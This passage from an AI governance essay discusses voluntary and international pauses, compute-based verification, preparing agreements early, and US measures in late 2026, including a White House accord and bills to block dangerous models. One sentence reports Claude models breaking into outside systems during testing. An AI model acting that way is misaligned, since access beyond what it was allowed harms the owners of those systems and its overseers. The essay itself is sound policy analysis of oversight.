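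Bostrom finds it more attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing voluntarily. Such a pause needs no enforcement. It is unlikely to last too long, because it ends when a rival catches up, but it may well be too short.

Carlsmith's essay is about creating the ability to stop AI, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", before anyone knows whether stopping will be necessary. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about international agreements, but still fairly pessimistic overall. Developers could give a regulator confidential evidence that their next system is safe, much as aircraft makers do, and continue competing once they have approval.

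An agreement between rival countries is harder, though it may not require either to act against its own interests. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it rushes and wins, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to hold back, it may do the same, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. But it may rush if it expects the rival to. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether each can check what the other is doing.

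Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much easier to develop in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If AI agents made this progress twice as fast, both times would halve. Carlsmith therefore expects controls on chips to sustain a pause for a few years, but doubts that they could do so for decades.

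An international pause also needs a safe way to end. Inspectors may have to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether its new system is safe, and each country will fear that the inspectors will pass those secrets to its rival. Putting all advanced AI under a single project or a dominant country could avoid this problem, but it would concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith still considers the ability to restrain AI worth serious effort, alongside technical safety research, because even a short delay could be valuable.

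### Plans for later, and problems that cannot wait

Governments can prepare an agreement without yet supporting one. In AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, the engineer Eric Drexler accepts that countries will go on competing for now. He wants analysts to work out in advance how rivals could verify each other's behaviour and deploy defensive systems together, to study how national interests might change, and to build contacts with their counterparts abroad.

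Drexler expects that growing uncertainty about who would win an AI race will put pressure on existing policies. According to AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, leaders could then adopt plans they had never asked for. Preparing these plans is a useful hedge because little is lost if nobody uses them. However, the hedge relies on AI making verification and defence much faster to set up than in the past. If that speed-up comes only after the crisis, a late change of course will fail. Leaders would also still need inspectors and legal authority to carry out a plan.

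MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't leave every problem for a safe superintelligence to solve, because some problems will arrive before it does and some solutions will work only if people adopt them early. An agreement to share power is one such solution, because whoever gains a decisive lead will have less reason to sign. Similarly, the two companies in the earlier example had reason to share their research budgets only until they knew which would be lucky.

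Slow institutions are another reason to begin early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its actual speed. Officials facing decisions at that pace would have no time to hire experts or pass a law giving them the authority to act, though they might still be able to adjust the details of existing rules.

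### What governments could use in December 2026

The most immediate measure in the United States is an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

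On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Auditors may find dangers that a company has missed, but the accord does not let them or the government stop a model.

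Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Measure | Information it would provide | Power to stop it would create |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Findings of auditors the companies hire | None |
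| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government evaluations | Refuse approval for an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest gate, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a gate at release may come too late for harm that begins inside a company, as when Claude models broke into outside systems during testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators where they could notice such problems earlier. It would also make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

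Its limits on capability growth come closest to Carlsmith's brakes, because the government could slow development without banning it. They also resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, if the regulator raises the limits as it learns more. But to enforce the limits, the regulator would need a reliable measure of capability.

Jared Kaplan's December post for Anthropic, on measures for pacing AI development, shows why it is difficult to design a limit that slows development. It reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A limit that applied only above that amount would have missed them, and a limit on pretraining loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning. The post can help a regulator choose what to measure, but the regulator would still need the power to slow a developer down.

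Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if it became law at once, they would not begin until mid-2028. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in the meantime. The government could use that time to hire evaluators and arrange secure ways to test models, neither of which would restrict developers.
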